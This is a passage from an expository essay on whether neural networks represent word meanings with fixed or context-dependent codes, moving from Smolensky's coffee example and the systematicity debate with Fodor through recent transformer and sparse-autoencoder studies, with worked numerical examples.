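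The table below shows the subtraction with invented numbers, first for a cup and then for a metal can of ground coffee. A 1 means the unit for that feature is active.

| Feature | Cup with coffee | Cup without | Coffee (cup) | Can with coffee | Can without | Coffee (can) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot liquid | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Burnt odour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brown | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
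| Touching porcelain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Touching metal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Handle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Metal wall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The cup gives (1,1,1,1,0,0,0) for coffee and the can gives (0,1,1,0,1,0,0). A standard way to compare two vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To calculate it, multiply the vectors feature by feature, add up the products and divide by the product of the vectors' lengths:

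2 / (√4 × √3) ≈ 0.58

So the two "coffee" vectors are related but not identical. Smolensky points out that starting with a tree or a man instead of a cup would give other "coffee" vectors.

Smolensky concludes that a state divides into constituents only approximately, because a feature such as "touching porcelain" comes from the coffee and the cup together. He also concludes that the context of a constituent is "manifest inside it". The written word "coffee" has the same letters in "cup with coffee" and "can with coffee", and its context is the words around it, but in the network the container changes which units make up the coffee pattern itself.

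A symbol system can apply the same rule to coffee in every context because the symbol is exactly the same each time. Smolensky thinks that approximate sameness works nearly as well in a network. The coffee vectors have a family resemblance, and the features they share have similar effects on later processing. If a later unit adds the values for "burnt odour" and "brown" and becomes active when the total reaches 2, it will respond to both the coffee in the cup and the coffee in the can. The network could then predict a bitter taste in either case.

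Approximate sameness can replace exact sameness only if the vectors are alike in the respects that later processing uses. Overall similarity would not ensure this. Black tea in a cup is hot, brown and touching porcelain but has no burnt odour, so its vector would be (1,0,1,1,0,0,0). The vector for coffee in a cup has a cosine similarity of about 0.87 to the tea vector, but only about 0.58 to the vector for coffee in a can. A network that grouped its states by overall similarity would therefore put coffee in a cup with tea and leave out coffee in a can.

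Lormand thinks the example contains no context-dependent representations. He reads each vector as a conjunction of its features. The vector from the cup means "hot liquid, with a burnt odour, brown, touching porcelain", and it would mean this in any context. It seems to depend on context only because Smolensky has labelled it "coffee". Lormand argues that the network needs a further state to represent the liquid in the cup and the grounds in the can as the same stuff, and he sees no reason why that state would not be a context-independent symbol for coffee.

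This is a good objection to the example, because every row of the table has the same meaning in every column. The units form a fixed code, and only the larger patterns vary. Smolensky says realistic features would be finer than these and harder to put into words, but that would not make their meanings vary. The unit that responds to "burnt odour" and "brown" also looks like the further state Lormand asks for.

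But a network may have no single state that responds to coffee in every context. Coffee growing on a tree is neither brown nor burnt-smelling, so a unit that responds to those properties would not respond to it. The network might connect the coffee on the tree with the coffee in the can in some other way, perhaps through a unit that responds to beans. It would then have several overlapping states, each useful across a range of contexts, which the weakened sense of representation allows. Whether trained networks work like this and how much of a word's internal state is specific to its context are empirical questions.

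Smolensky's theory of accuracy raises a different problem for the weakened sense, which requires that a particular state can be wrong. He proposes that a system's internal states are accurate to the extent that the system meets its goals, such as predicting what it has not yet observed. Because so many states contribute to each result, he thinks a failure generally cannot be attributed to any one of them. That may be true of a whole network in ordinary use, but in the small example above, if a burnt-smelling brown soup led the network to predict a bitter taste, we could trace the mistake to one unit. Researchers who can intervene on individual states can attempt the same in larger networks.

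### How word meanings shift with context

Smolensky's coffee vectors were hypothetical, but psychologists had evidence that human concepts also vary with context. In 1982 Lawrence Barsalou had people read a sentence about a thing and then decide whether the thing had a certain property. They were quicker to agree that a roof can be walked on after reading about a roof creaking under a repairman than after reading about a roof's renovation. For other properties the sentence made little difference. People were about as quick to agree that skunks smell bad after a sentence about a skunk under a willow as after one about a skunk's stench. Some of what people know about a thing therefore seems to come to mind whenever they read its name, and some only when the context makes it relevant.

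Douglas Medin and Edward Shoben found in 1988 that people judge grey hair to be more like white hair than black hair, but grey clouds to be more like black clouds than white ones. If "grey" contributed the same point on a scale from white to black in both phrases, the two judgements should have matched.

These findings are hard to reconcile with strong compositionality, the view that people compute the meaning of a phrase from context-free meanings of its words. Weak compositionality allows the meanings of the words to adjust to one another as they combine. A distributed network could make these adjustments by constraint satisfaction. Each connection makes two units more or less likely to be active together, and the network settles on the pattern that best fits all the connections.

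Smolensky describes a network of this sort that he helped to build from people's descriptions of rooms. It represented 40 features of rooms, such as having a ceiling or containing a toilet. When the researchers specified that a room had a ceiling and an oven, the network filled in the rest of a typical kitchen, including a coffee pot but no fireplace. It had no unit for kitchens and no rule about them. Its inferences from the oven depended on the rest of the input, because the other connections could outweigh any single one.

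The psychological evidence is consistent with words contributing something constant. A classical theorist could say that "grey" always means a shade between white and black, and that people's knowledge of ageing and storms explains why their judgments about it vary with context. Similarly, a good book is enjoyable to read and a good rest is refreshing, but "good" might mean in both cases that the thing satisfies the interest people normally take in things of its kind. The meaning of the phrase would then vary according to a fixed rule. This reply is convincing for "good", but for the roof example it requires a boundary between what the word means and what people know about roofs, and it is far from clear where that is.

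Weak compositionality is also compatible with a good deal of systematicity. Someone who understands "grey hair" and "black clouds" will normally understand "grey clouds", even if "grey" has a slightly different meaning in "grey clouds" than in "grey hair".

### Binding fillers to roles

The coffee example does not explain how a network could distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". If the network simply adds a vector for John to a vector for Mary, it gets the same total either way. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, offers a solution, in work that he says began as a response to Fodor and Pylyshyn. He treats a structure as a set of roles, such as the one who loves and the one who is loved, and calls whatever occupies a role its filler. The network has a vector for each role and each filler. To bind a filler to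 a role, it multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, an operation called the tensor product and written ⊗. It then adds the results:

state = (filler 1 ⊗ role 1) + (filler 2 ⊗ role 2) + …

Suppose that John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the lover role is (1, 1) and the loved role is (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "John loves Mary" is:

- John ⊗ lover = (1, 1, 2, 2)
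- Mary ⊗ loved = (3, −3, 1, −1)
- total = (4, −2, 3, 1)

For "Mary loves John" the fillers swap roles, and the total is (4, 2, 3, −1). The two thoughts have different vectors, although plain addition would have given (4, 3) for both.

The network can also recover the fillers. To find the lover in (4, −2, 3, 1), it splits the state into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1), multiplies each pair entry by entry by the lover role (1, 1), and adds up the two products. It then divides each sum by 2, the squared length of the role vector. The first pair gives 1 and the second gives 2, so the lover is (1, 2), or John. The same steps with the loved role give (3, 1), or Mary.

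Recovery is exact only if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Vectors of two numbers allow only two such roles, so a network with more roles needs longer vectors. Smolensky shows that if a structure is too large for the network, the fillers begin to interfere with one another, but performance declines gradually.

This tensor product scheme is closer to a classical code than the coffee example is, because its states vary with context but keep each filler's identity intact. John's vector is (1, 2) whether he loves or is loved. Context enters through his role, which the network adds by one fixed rule and removes by another. The coffee vectors from the cup and the can don't derive from a common coffee vector, so no such rule turns one into the other.

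Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, describes Smolensky's vectors as encodings of classical tree structures but denies that they solve the problem of systematicity. According to *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, a blog report on a discussion of Smolensky's 2006 book, Smolensky was surprised that Fodor and his allies had chosen him as "the enemy", because unlike most connectionists he wanted to implement symbolic structures in networks rather than eliminate them.

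### Whether the constituents are really there

Fodor and McLaughlin (1991), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, a paper that first appeared in 1990, deny that tensor products contain constituents in the sense that matters. A classical constituent is present whenever the whole is present. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, gives the example that nobody can write "Jack loves Jill" without writing "Jack". But John's vector, (1, 2), appears nowhere in (4, −2, 3, 1). Fodor and McLaughlin's objection is roughly this:

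1. A mental process can respond to a constituent only if the constituent is there to affect it.
2. When a network is in a tensor product state, the fillers are not there.
3. Therefore, no process can respond to the fillers, and they cannot explain systematicity.

Aydede observes in *Language of Thought* that they support the first premise only by asking, in effect, how else a process could respond to structure.

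One possible answer is that a later unit can respond to the filler of a single role. Suppose the unit adds the first two numbers in the state and halves the result. It gets 1 for "John loves Mary" and 3 for "Mary loves John". If Bill is (2, 0), it gets 2 for "Bill loves Mary" and 1 for "John loves Bill". Its activity therefore depends only on who does the loving. The unit responds to numbers that are physically present, and those numbers depend on the filler. Similarly, an oboe and a trumpet playing together move a microphone's diaphragm in a single complicated motion, but a suitable filter will respond to the oboe alone.

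Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that this unit has begun to extract the filler, and that the processing after extraction is classical. Chalmers designed an experiment that avoids extraction. He used a type of network, invented by Jordan Pollack, that compresses a sentence and its grammatical structure into 13 numbers, from which it can rebuild the sentence. Chalmers had it encode 125 active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their passives ("Michael is loved by John"). He then trained a second network to turn the code for an active sentence directly into the code for its passive.

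Chalmers trained the second network on 75 pairs of sentences. When he gave it the codes for the other 50 active sentences, all 50 outputs decoded to the correct passive. A network trained to turn passives into actives did equally well. Neither network rebuilt any words along the way, and memorisation cannot explain the results because the test sentences were new.

The experiment was tiny, with sentences that all had the same form and five choices for each position, and training used more than half of them. Chalmers did not present it as a model of how people learn. But Fodor and McLaughlin had suggested that such processing couldn't happen, and one clear case is enough to refute that. The experiment is also better evidence for context-dependent constituents than tensor products are. Pollack's network represents a word differently depending on its position in the sentence, whereas a tensor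 product multiplies a fixed pattern for John by a role.

Lormand doubts that compressed codes could support reasoning in general. He compares them to abbreviations that clerks use to save space on a blackboard. To draw an inference, the clerks must first write the sentence out in full, or else learn separately what to do with every abbreviation. Chalmers's network is a counterexample for one grammatical transformation, because it worked directly on the compressed codes and still generalised. It doesn't show that a network could carry out a long chain of reasoning in the same way.

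Fodor and McLaughlin also object that a vector has no unique set of parts. The state (4, −2, 3, 1) is the sum of John ⊗ lover and Mary ⊗ loved, but also of countless other pairs of vectors. Guarini replies that one could also cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". These are the wrong pieces because a classical system has machinery that uses the spaces to find words. In a tensor product network, the machinery that separates fillers from roles has the same function. This seems right, and it means that one cannot identify a state's constituents without knowing how the rest of the network uses it.

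Even if the constituents can affect processing, it is not obvious which side has won. Aydede argues that such a network would have a language of thought, because he reads Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition as requiring compositional representations and processes that respond to their structure, but not parts that sit side by side like words on a page. Guarini thinks the presence of the parts is essential to the classical theory, so the success of tensor products would refute it. They disagree more about how broadly to use the term "language of thought" than about what the networks do. Neither outcome would establish that constituents can vary as freely as in the coffee example, since the fillers in a tensor product are constant.

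Smolensky's account also differs from the classical theory in treating descriptions in terms of concepts and rules as only approximately true of a network. He illustrates this with a model that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as how the voltages change when a resistance increases. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the model always obeys Ohm's law, as if the law were written down inside it. Given contradictory information, it violates the law where necessary but still satisfies as many of the circuit's constraints as it can. Exact predictions are possible only at the level of individual units.

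Fodor and McLaughlin answer that lower levels of description are often more precise, but that this does not discredit the higher ones. This fairly defends psychology, but it also supports the weakened sense of representation. If an approximate description can be legitimate, then "this state represents coffee" can be a good explanation of what a network does even if no pattern stands for coffee in every context.

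### Whether systematicity has to be guaranteed

Fodor and McLaughlin's last objection is that connectionists have shown only that a network can be systematic. The same kind of network could also be wired to represent "John loves Mary" only if it can represent the last of the Mohicans. People's abilities to think different thoughts don't depend on each other in this arbitrary way, and Fodor and McLaughlin want a theory that explains why they couldn't. On the classical theory, a mind that can build the thought "John loves Mary" has everything it needs to build "Mary loves John".

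Guarini replies that tensor products provide the same guarantee. If a network has vectors for John, Mary, loving and the roles, multiplication and addition will produce every arrangement of them. This is true, but it doesn't explain why a network that learns from experience should end up with tensor products. Chalmers says the objection tests for the wrong thing, because a brain wired differently might not be systematic either. He says connectionists need to explain why normal development reliably produces a systematic mind, and admits they had no such explanation.

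Evolution alone is unlikely to supply one. Lormand imagines an insect that can have only four thoughts, namely that warm food, cold food, warm water or cold water is near. It might be born with a separate unit for each. People have vast numbers of thoughts, which differ from one person to the next, so evolution would have to give them a general mechanism for combining concepts, and the two sides disagree about that mechanism.

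Neither side gave in. Some years after the argument began, *On being systematically connectionist* reported that no major supporter of the classical view had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge. Two decades after it began, McLaughlin (2009) was still pressing the original dilemma in *Systematicity redux*.

Researchers can now study how systematicity develops as they train networks. In 2025 Florian Redhardt and colleagues trained standard networks on families of tasks built from shared components. The networks succeeded on new combinations of the components when they were large enough, had enough data, and had trained on a wide enough range of the possible tasks. When a network succeeded, a linear probe could identify a task's components from the network's internal states.

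In the same year, Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a transformer on short programs in which a variable could stand for a number or for another variable. The model had to follow chains of up to four steps to find a variable's value. At first it guessed, then it relied on a shortcut that often failed, and finally it learned a general method. Interventions showed that it used its activation vectors as a memory and attention to move values between positions.

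These results supply part of the explanation that Chalmers said was missing, because the networks learned to combine components without having that ability built in. They do not show the necessity that Fodor and McLaughlin asked for, since success depended on the range of training tasks in one experiment and came late in training in the other. The components that the probe found were fairly stable, like the fillers in a tensor product. But the tasks were artificial and had clear-cut components, which the word "coffee" in ordinary text may not have.

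## How much of a word's internal state is specific to its use

The components in those experiments were stable partly because the researchers built the tasks out of separate parts. Ordinary words may not have such stable components. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) examines how far a word's embedding determines its states in later layers. It compares this question to an old dispute in the philosophy of language about how much of a word's meaning on a particular occasion comes from an invariant meaning and how much from the circumstances.

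Kawin Ethayarajh found in 2019 that a word's states become less alike across sentences in the upper layers, as *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) recounts. This may be because the layers keep a constant vector for the word and add a separate vector for its use, in which case the parts would still be atomic. Or the vector for a particular use might differ from one word to the next. In *Everyone Was Right*, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much of each happens.

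### Splitting a state into word, class and interaction

Houghton and colleagues study words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. They average a word's activation vectors over its uses in one class, and write the average for word i in class c as a sum:

M[i,c] = μ + α(i) + β(c) + γ(i,c)

Here μ is the mean of all the averages, α(i) is what the word contributes in either class, and β(c) is what the class contributes to every word. The interaction is γ(i,c). For "walk" as a verb, it is the part of the state not shared with "walk" as a noun or with other verbs.

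Suppose a model's vectors had only two numbers, and two words had these averages:

| | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| walk | (4, 0) | (4, 4) |
| run | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

The mean of all four vectors is (2, 1.5). The two vectors for "walk" average (4, 2), so the word part for "walk" is (4, 2) − (2, 1.5) = (2, 0.5). The two verb vectors average (2, 3), so the class part for verbs is (0, 1.5). Adding the mean, the word part and the class part gives (4, 3.5). The actual vector for "walk" as a verb is (4, 4), so the interaction is (0, 0.5).

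The interaction is nonzero because going from noun to verb moves "walk" by (0, 4) but "run" by only (0, 2). If every word moved by the same amount, the interaction would be zero and "verb" would behave as an atomic feature. Smolensky's coffee vectors, which differed between the cup and the can, would also produce an interaction.

The size of each part is its share of the total squared length. In the example, the squared lengths are 4.25 for the word part (about 63%), 2.25 for the class part (about 33%) and 0.25 for the interaction (about 4%).

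With real text, accidental differences between sentences could look like an interaction, because the interaction is whatever remains after the other parts are accounted for. A typical word in the study has only 15 to 19 uses in each class. Houghton and colleagues therefore divide the uses into two halves, decompose each half separately and count only what the halves agree on. They checked this method on simulated vectors. It recovered about 10% when they built in an interaction of 10%, and it falsely detected an interaction in roughly 5% of cases when they built in none, which was the rate they intended.

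### Results from six language models

The six models have between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Three learned from a small corpus of text of the kind available to children, and the other three, from the Pythia family, learned from about a hundred times as many tokens of general text. Houghton and colleagues ran them on about 41,000 English sentences with grammatical annotations. They compared noun and verb uses of 78 words, and subject and object uses of 49 nouns. In the final layer, the shares across the six models were:

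| Part | Noun or verb | Subject or object |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 66–85% | 83–90% |
| Class | 5–10% | 4–8% |
| Interaction | 10–24% | 5–9% |

The interaction was below 1% at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet used any context, and grew with depth.

The word part is by far the largest, but it cancels out when we measure how a word's state changes from noun to verb. In the invented example, the squared length of that change is 16 for "walk" and 4 for "run", an average of 10. The shared shift of (0, 3) accounts for 9 of this and the interaction for 1, so 10% of the change is specific to the word. The same calculation on the models' shares gives 59% to 75% for the change from noun to verb, and 48% to 63% for the change from subject to object. A single "verb direction" would therefore leave out most of what distinguishes a word's verb uses from its noun uses.

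These shares describe averages, and individual occurrences vary much more. The word accounts for 19% to 38% of the variation between them, the class for 1% to 3%, and the interaction for 2% to 8%. The other 56% to 72% comes from the particular context. Some of that probably has little to do with the word, since the state at "walk" also has to help the model predict what comes next.

An interaction can mean that words move different distances along the same line or that they move in different directions. In the invented example, "walk" and "run" move along the same line and "walk" moves further, so a probe for verbs could still use that line for both words. In the language models, between 7% and 24% of the interaction lies within the directions that the word and class parts span, which is 3.5 to 11 times what chance would produce. The interaction therefore cannot be neatly separated from the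 word and class parts, although those two parts are almost at right angles to each other, with an overlap below 1%. But at least three quarters of the interaction lies outside the directions those parts span, so words differ in the direction they move as well as the distance.

Houghton and colleagues then tested whether these word-specific differences carry information about the class. In the largest model of each family, they removed the shared class direction from every state and trained a separate probe for each word. The probes distinguished noun uses from verb uses with an accuracy of 0.90 in one model and 0.94 in the other, and subjects from objects with 0.80 and 0.84, where chance was 0.50. Removing the shared direction makes the two classes the same on average across words, so a single linear probe for all the words could hardly have distinguished them. The states still carry information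 about the class, but they encode it differently for each word.

Nouns often follow "the" and verbs often follow "to", so Houghton and colleagues tested whether the interaction only reflects the preceding words. They predicted each state from the state one position earlier, using a rule they fitted to other words. The prediction accounted for only 8% to 21% of the interaction in the final layer, and a more flexible rule changed this by at most three percentage points.

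The contents may also differ, as well as the vehicles. "Book" usually names a thing to read when it is a noun, but as a verb it means to reserve, so a word-specific difference between its noun and verb states might reflect a difference in meaning. This objection applies less to the comparison of subjects and objects, because "dog" means the same in "the dog slept" and "she fed the dog". The interaction is smaller there, which suggests that changes of meaning may explain some of the noun–verb result. But it does not disappear, and the probes still work, so the subject–object comparison is the study's best evidence for vehicle variation.

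### An interaction where the language has none

Houghton and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial languages, in which they controlled how much the next token depended on the word, its class and the combination of the two. Each language had 60 words and four classes, and each word occurred 24 times in every class. The networks had a single hidden layer, which was linear in some networks and in others applied ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

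Across 37,800 training runs, a stronger interaction in the language generally led to a stronger one in the network. But ReLU networks often developed a small interaction even when the language had none. Its median share was about 0.6% in the widest networks, and the test detected an interaction in 45% of runs, compared with the 5% expected from false alarms. The linear networks could not develop an interaction when the language had none, because a linear layer turns a sum of inputs into a sum of outputs.

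A single ReLU unit is enough to show the cause. Suppose it receives 1 from "walk", −1 from "run", 0 from "noun" and 2 from "verb", and adds up what it receives:

| | Sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| walk, noun | 1 | 1 |
| walk, verb | 3 | 3 |
| run, noun | −1 | 0 |
| run, verb | 1 | 1 |

Before ReLU, using either word as a verb adds 2 to its value. After ReLU, it adds 2 for "walk" but only 1 for "run", although nothing in the input was specific to either combination of word and part of speech.

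An interaction is therefore not proof that a model has learned something about a particular word in a particular class. Some of the interaction in transformers may be a by-product of their many nonlinear steps. The interactions in the six language models are at least eight times as large as the 0.6% in the artificial networks, but those networks have only one hidden layer, so they are a poor guide to how much interaction a transformer with 24 layers would produce by accident.

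Nonlinear steps don't always produce a large interaction. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences such as rolls of a biased die, where the network had to infer which die had produced the rolls. In much of the network, the states were close to the sum of one vector for the die and one for the latest roll. This description failed for sequences with hidden strings of nested brackets, whose history has no short summary.

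Even an accidental interaction counts against a fixed code, because the vehicle still changes with the combination. The ReLU networks are an unusually clear case of the vehicle varying while the content stays the same. Their states contained something specific to individual words in a class, although the language did not. This undermines the inference from a difference between two states to a difference in what they represent.

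### Whether the stable part is a stable meaning

The word part of the internal state, which is large and stays the same across classes, could identify the word without specifying a meaning, much as the spelling of "bank" is the same in both of its senses. A defender of fixed codes might cite this part as evidence, but it does not necessarily show that the word has a fixed meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, separated these possibilities using 407 ambiguous words and nine models with up to 70 billion parameters. They measured how similarly feed-forward neurons respond to the same word in two unrelated senses, and to two words with the same sense. In every model, the responses were more similar for the same word than for synonyms. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for synonyms.

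Sharing a word made internal states more similar than sharing a meaning did, but this advantage shrank with depth. Ait Hou and Hwa express the advantage as a fraction of the gap in similarity between the most similar pairs (same word, same sense) and the least similar (different word, different sense). In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the fraction fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last. In a model with 13 billion parameters, it fell from 0.91 to 0.26.

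Many of the neurons responded to a word regardless of its sense. In GPT-2, probes on such neurons identified the word about 85% of the time but its sense no better than chance. So at least some of what stays constant across a word's uses seems to be the word's form. For a code to be fixed, the form and the meaning must stay together. The synonyms are further evidence of vehicle variation, since similar meanings had rather different vehicles, although few synonyms mean exactly the same thing.

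### Larger models and other kinds of input

Houghton and colleagues tested two grammatical distinctions in one language, using models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The word part also accounted for less of the variation between tokens in their larger models. In the noun–verb data, its share was 36% in the smallest child-text model and 26% in the largest.

In larger models, a word's internal state still depends heavily on which word it is. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) examines the states closest to each of 10,000 noun states from a model with 8 billion parameters. In the early and middle layers, nearly all of a state's closest neighbours came from other uses of the same noun. By the last layers, the proportion had fallen to between 0.2 and 0.4 in samples with many different nouns. This is still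 far above chance, which would give less than 0.001 with thousands of nouns.

*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) seems to contradict Houghton and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because they count different things as context. The paper splits each state into the token's original embedding and everything the layers have added. The embedding keeps a length of about 3.1, while the additions grow from 6.3 after the first layer to 9.7 by layer 23 and point partly in the opposite direction, as if the context were overwriting the word. But this method treats everything the layers add as context, even what they add every time the word occurs. Houghton and colleagues would count that constant addition as part of the word.

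How much of a word's state is specific to its use also differs between words. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) compared the states for each word across 128 sentences in a model with about a billion parameters. The states varied more from sentence to sentence for words whose embeddings carried little information of their own. A single percentage for a whole vocabulary therefore doesn't show that some words are much closer to a fixed code than others.

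Some tasks require an interaction between words. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on prompts such as one saying that January is to March as May is to a month the model must supply, with the same time between the months in each pair. Neither "January" nor "March" alone determines the two-month gap, so only an interaction between them can carry it. In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, the interaction between the first two months varied with the gap, and later a three-way interaction varied with the answer.

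These interactions carry new content, so they are not simply cases of vehicle variation. They can also be fairly stable. Arora and colleagues replaced the interaction from a prompt about months with one from a prompt about hours, and the model still performed well on the months. The same vehicle for the combination of two words worked in both contexts.

Similar measurements on image models suggest why keeping much of a state additive may be useful. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) tried to reconstruct the states for pictures by adding one vector for each property, such as shape, size and colour. The sums accounted for 40% to 60% of the relevant variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Probes also identified properties in unfamiliar combinations more accurately when a model's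 states were closer to such sums. This is roughly what we would expect from Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, since parts that stay the same are easier to recombine. But the models did a good deal of this recombining with parts that were only partly stable.

### Between a fixed code and pure context

The evidence suggests that the vehicle for a word varies with context but has a large stable part. The interaction in Houghton and colleagues' study is not zero, as it would be if the model's states were a fixed code of atomic features. Knowing the word also tells us more about the state than it would if context alone determined it, although some of the stable part may identify the word's form and not its meaning.

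The findings on grammatical class also fit the first condition of the weakened sense, that a state carries information about a content across a range of contexts. The shared verb direction carries information about grammatical class across many words, while each word-specific difference carries it across many sentences that use one word. Houghton and colleagues did not intervene on the word-specific differences, so their study does not show whether the models use them.

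## Whether learned features are atoms, and what graded features show

Houghton and colleagues decided in advance which parts of a word's state to look for: the word, its grammatical class and the interaction between them. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders instead train a second network to find the parts. Most of these researchers assume that a language model builds each activation vector by adding up features that are the same in every text. If this is right, the features are atomic, and a state depends on context only through which features are present and how strongly.

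### The linear representation hypothesis

This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

f(x) = Az(x)

Here x is a text, and f(x) is the activation vector that the model computes for it, a list of d numbers. A is a grid of numbers with M columns, one for each feature, and each column is that feature's direction. z(x) is a list of M numbers that specify how active each feature is in the text. To multiply A by z(x), we scale each direction by its feature's activity and add up the results:

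f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

For the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", the active features might include tennis, Novak Djokovic, England and decisive victories.

The text affects z but not A, so a feature for tennis adds the same direction to the state whatever else the text is about. Such a feature is atomic even though it is graded. Its activity in z can take any value from zero upwards, so a passing mention of a cat might give the cat feature an activity of 0.3, and an article about cats might give it an activity of 2.

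An activation vector has a few thousand numbers, but texts can be about far more than a few thousand things, so the number of features, M, has to be much larger than the number of dimensions, d. Researchers call this superposition. The features' directions can't all be at right angles, so active features can interfere with one another. The hypothesis therefore requires that only a few features are active in any one text.

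Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that a model could add its features linearly even if a linear probe can't recover them. Even when a probe can recover a feature, it may need a different direction from the one the model adds. Suppose a layer with two neurons adds (1, 0) for cats and (1, 1) for happiness. If a text has a cat activity of 2 and a happiness activity of 3, the layer's state is (5, 3). The probe (1, −1) recovers the cat activity, since 5 − 3 = 2, and the probe (0, 1) recovers the happiness activity. "The cat direction" could therefore mean either (1, 0), which the model adds, or (1, −1), which the probe uses.

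Linear reading also requires more neurons. If the number of features active at once doubles, a layer needs roughly four times as many neurons for linear probes to recover them all, but only about twice as many if the probes can use any method. Garg and colleagues prove that in both cases the total number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

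Researchers can record f(x) for as many texts as they like, but they know neither A nor z. A sparse autoencoder learns an estimate of both by compressing and rebuilding activation vectors. In the version that Peng and colleagues use, it works as follows:

1. An encoder multiplies the activation vector by a grid of weights, which gives a score for every feature in the dictionary.
2. The autoencoder replaces negative scores with zero and keeps only the k highest of the rest. These are its estimate of z(x).
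3. A decoder multiplies each remaining score by that feature's direction and adds up the results. The directions are its estimate of A.
4. Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce the squared distance between the rebuilt vector and the original, averaged over many texts.

Suppose the dictionary has four features, k is 2, and the scores for a text are 2.1, −0.4, 0.3 and 1.2. The autoencoder keeps the two largest scores, 2.1 and 1.2. If the directions for those two features are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), the rebuilt vector is (2.1, 0.72, 0.96). If the original was (2, 0.8, 1), the squared error is 0.018.

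Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, regardless of what the features mean. Researchers usually label a feature by showing another language model texts that activate it and asking for a description. They can then test the description by having a model use it to predict the feature's activity on other texts.

The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary and the number of features that can be active at once. If a network's states consist of atoms, different reasonable choices should lead to much the same features.

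### Dictionaries that disagree

Autoencoders trained on the same data from the same model often learn different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained such autoencoders, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

Features also split as dictionaries grow. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet and found a broad San Francisco feature in a small dictionary. A larger dictionary had features for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio, with similar directions. In a larger dictionary, a broad feature can disappear or stop responding to cases that the narrow features now cover, so it doesn't look like a basic unit. The added detail wouldn't be a problem if the broad feature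 remained alongside the narrow ones.

These results show that the dictionaries are not complete and accurate lists of atoms, but they leave open whether there are atoms to list. Two people listing a few chemical elements from memory might also produce different lists and include some compounds.

### Coffee and coffins

Labels can also hide how a feature responds to context. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined ready-made autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

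A feature in layer 18 labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" behaved as expected. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and most strongly to the words closest in meaning to "coffee". Ronge and colleagues also wrote sentences with four degrees of relevance to coffee, from one about quantum physics to one about a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, and the feature's activity rose with each degree. When they prompted the model with "My favorite drink is", it completed the sentence with a margarita, but after they strengthened the feature, it completed the sentence with coffee. These results are good evidence that the feature is graded and has fairly stable content.

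Another feature, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee" but also responded to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin. The feature seems to respond to the letters "coff". A feature labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" responded just as readily to a photographer's exposure settings, and suppressing it also affected what the model wrote about photography.

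These examples are stronger evidence against the labels than against atoms, because a stable feature with a misleading label can look like a feature whose content varies. A feature for "coff" can contribute the same direction to every text that contains those letters. If it does, it is atomic, but its content is a piece of spelling, not drinks. The "exposure" feature likewise seems to have one content, the word in any sense, as did many of the neurons that Ait Hou and Hwa tested.

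Ronge and colleagues also report that the effect of strengthening a feature depends on the layer, the context and how much the feature is strengthened. This is a more serious problem for the view that each feature has a single role, because the feature's direction can stay the same while its effects on later processing change.

### Why a sparse dictionary might be unique

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case for atoms. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis is exactly true, so that some dictionary A satisfies f(x) = Az(x) for every text, with at most K features active at once and with directions distinct enough that the state determines the activities. They then prove a uniqueness theorem that holds if the texts contain a rich enough variety of feature combinations.

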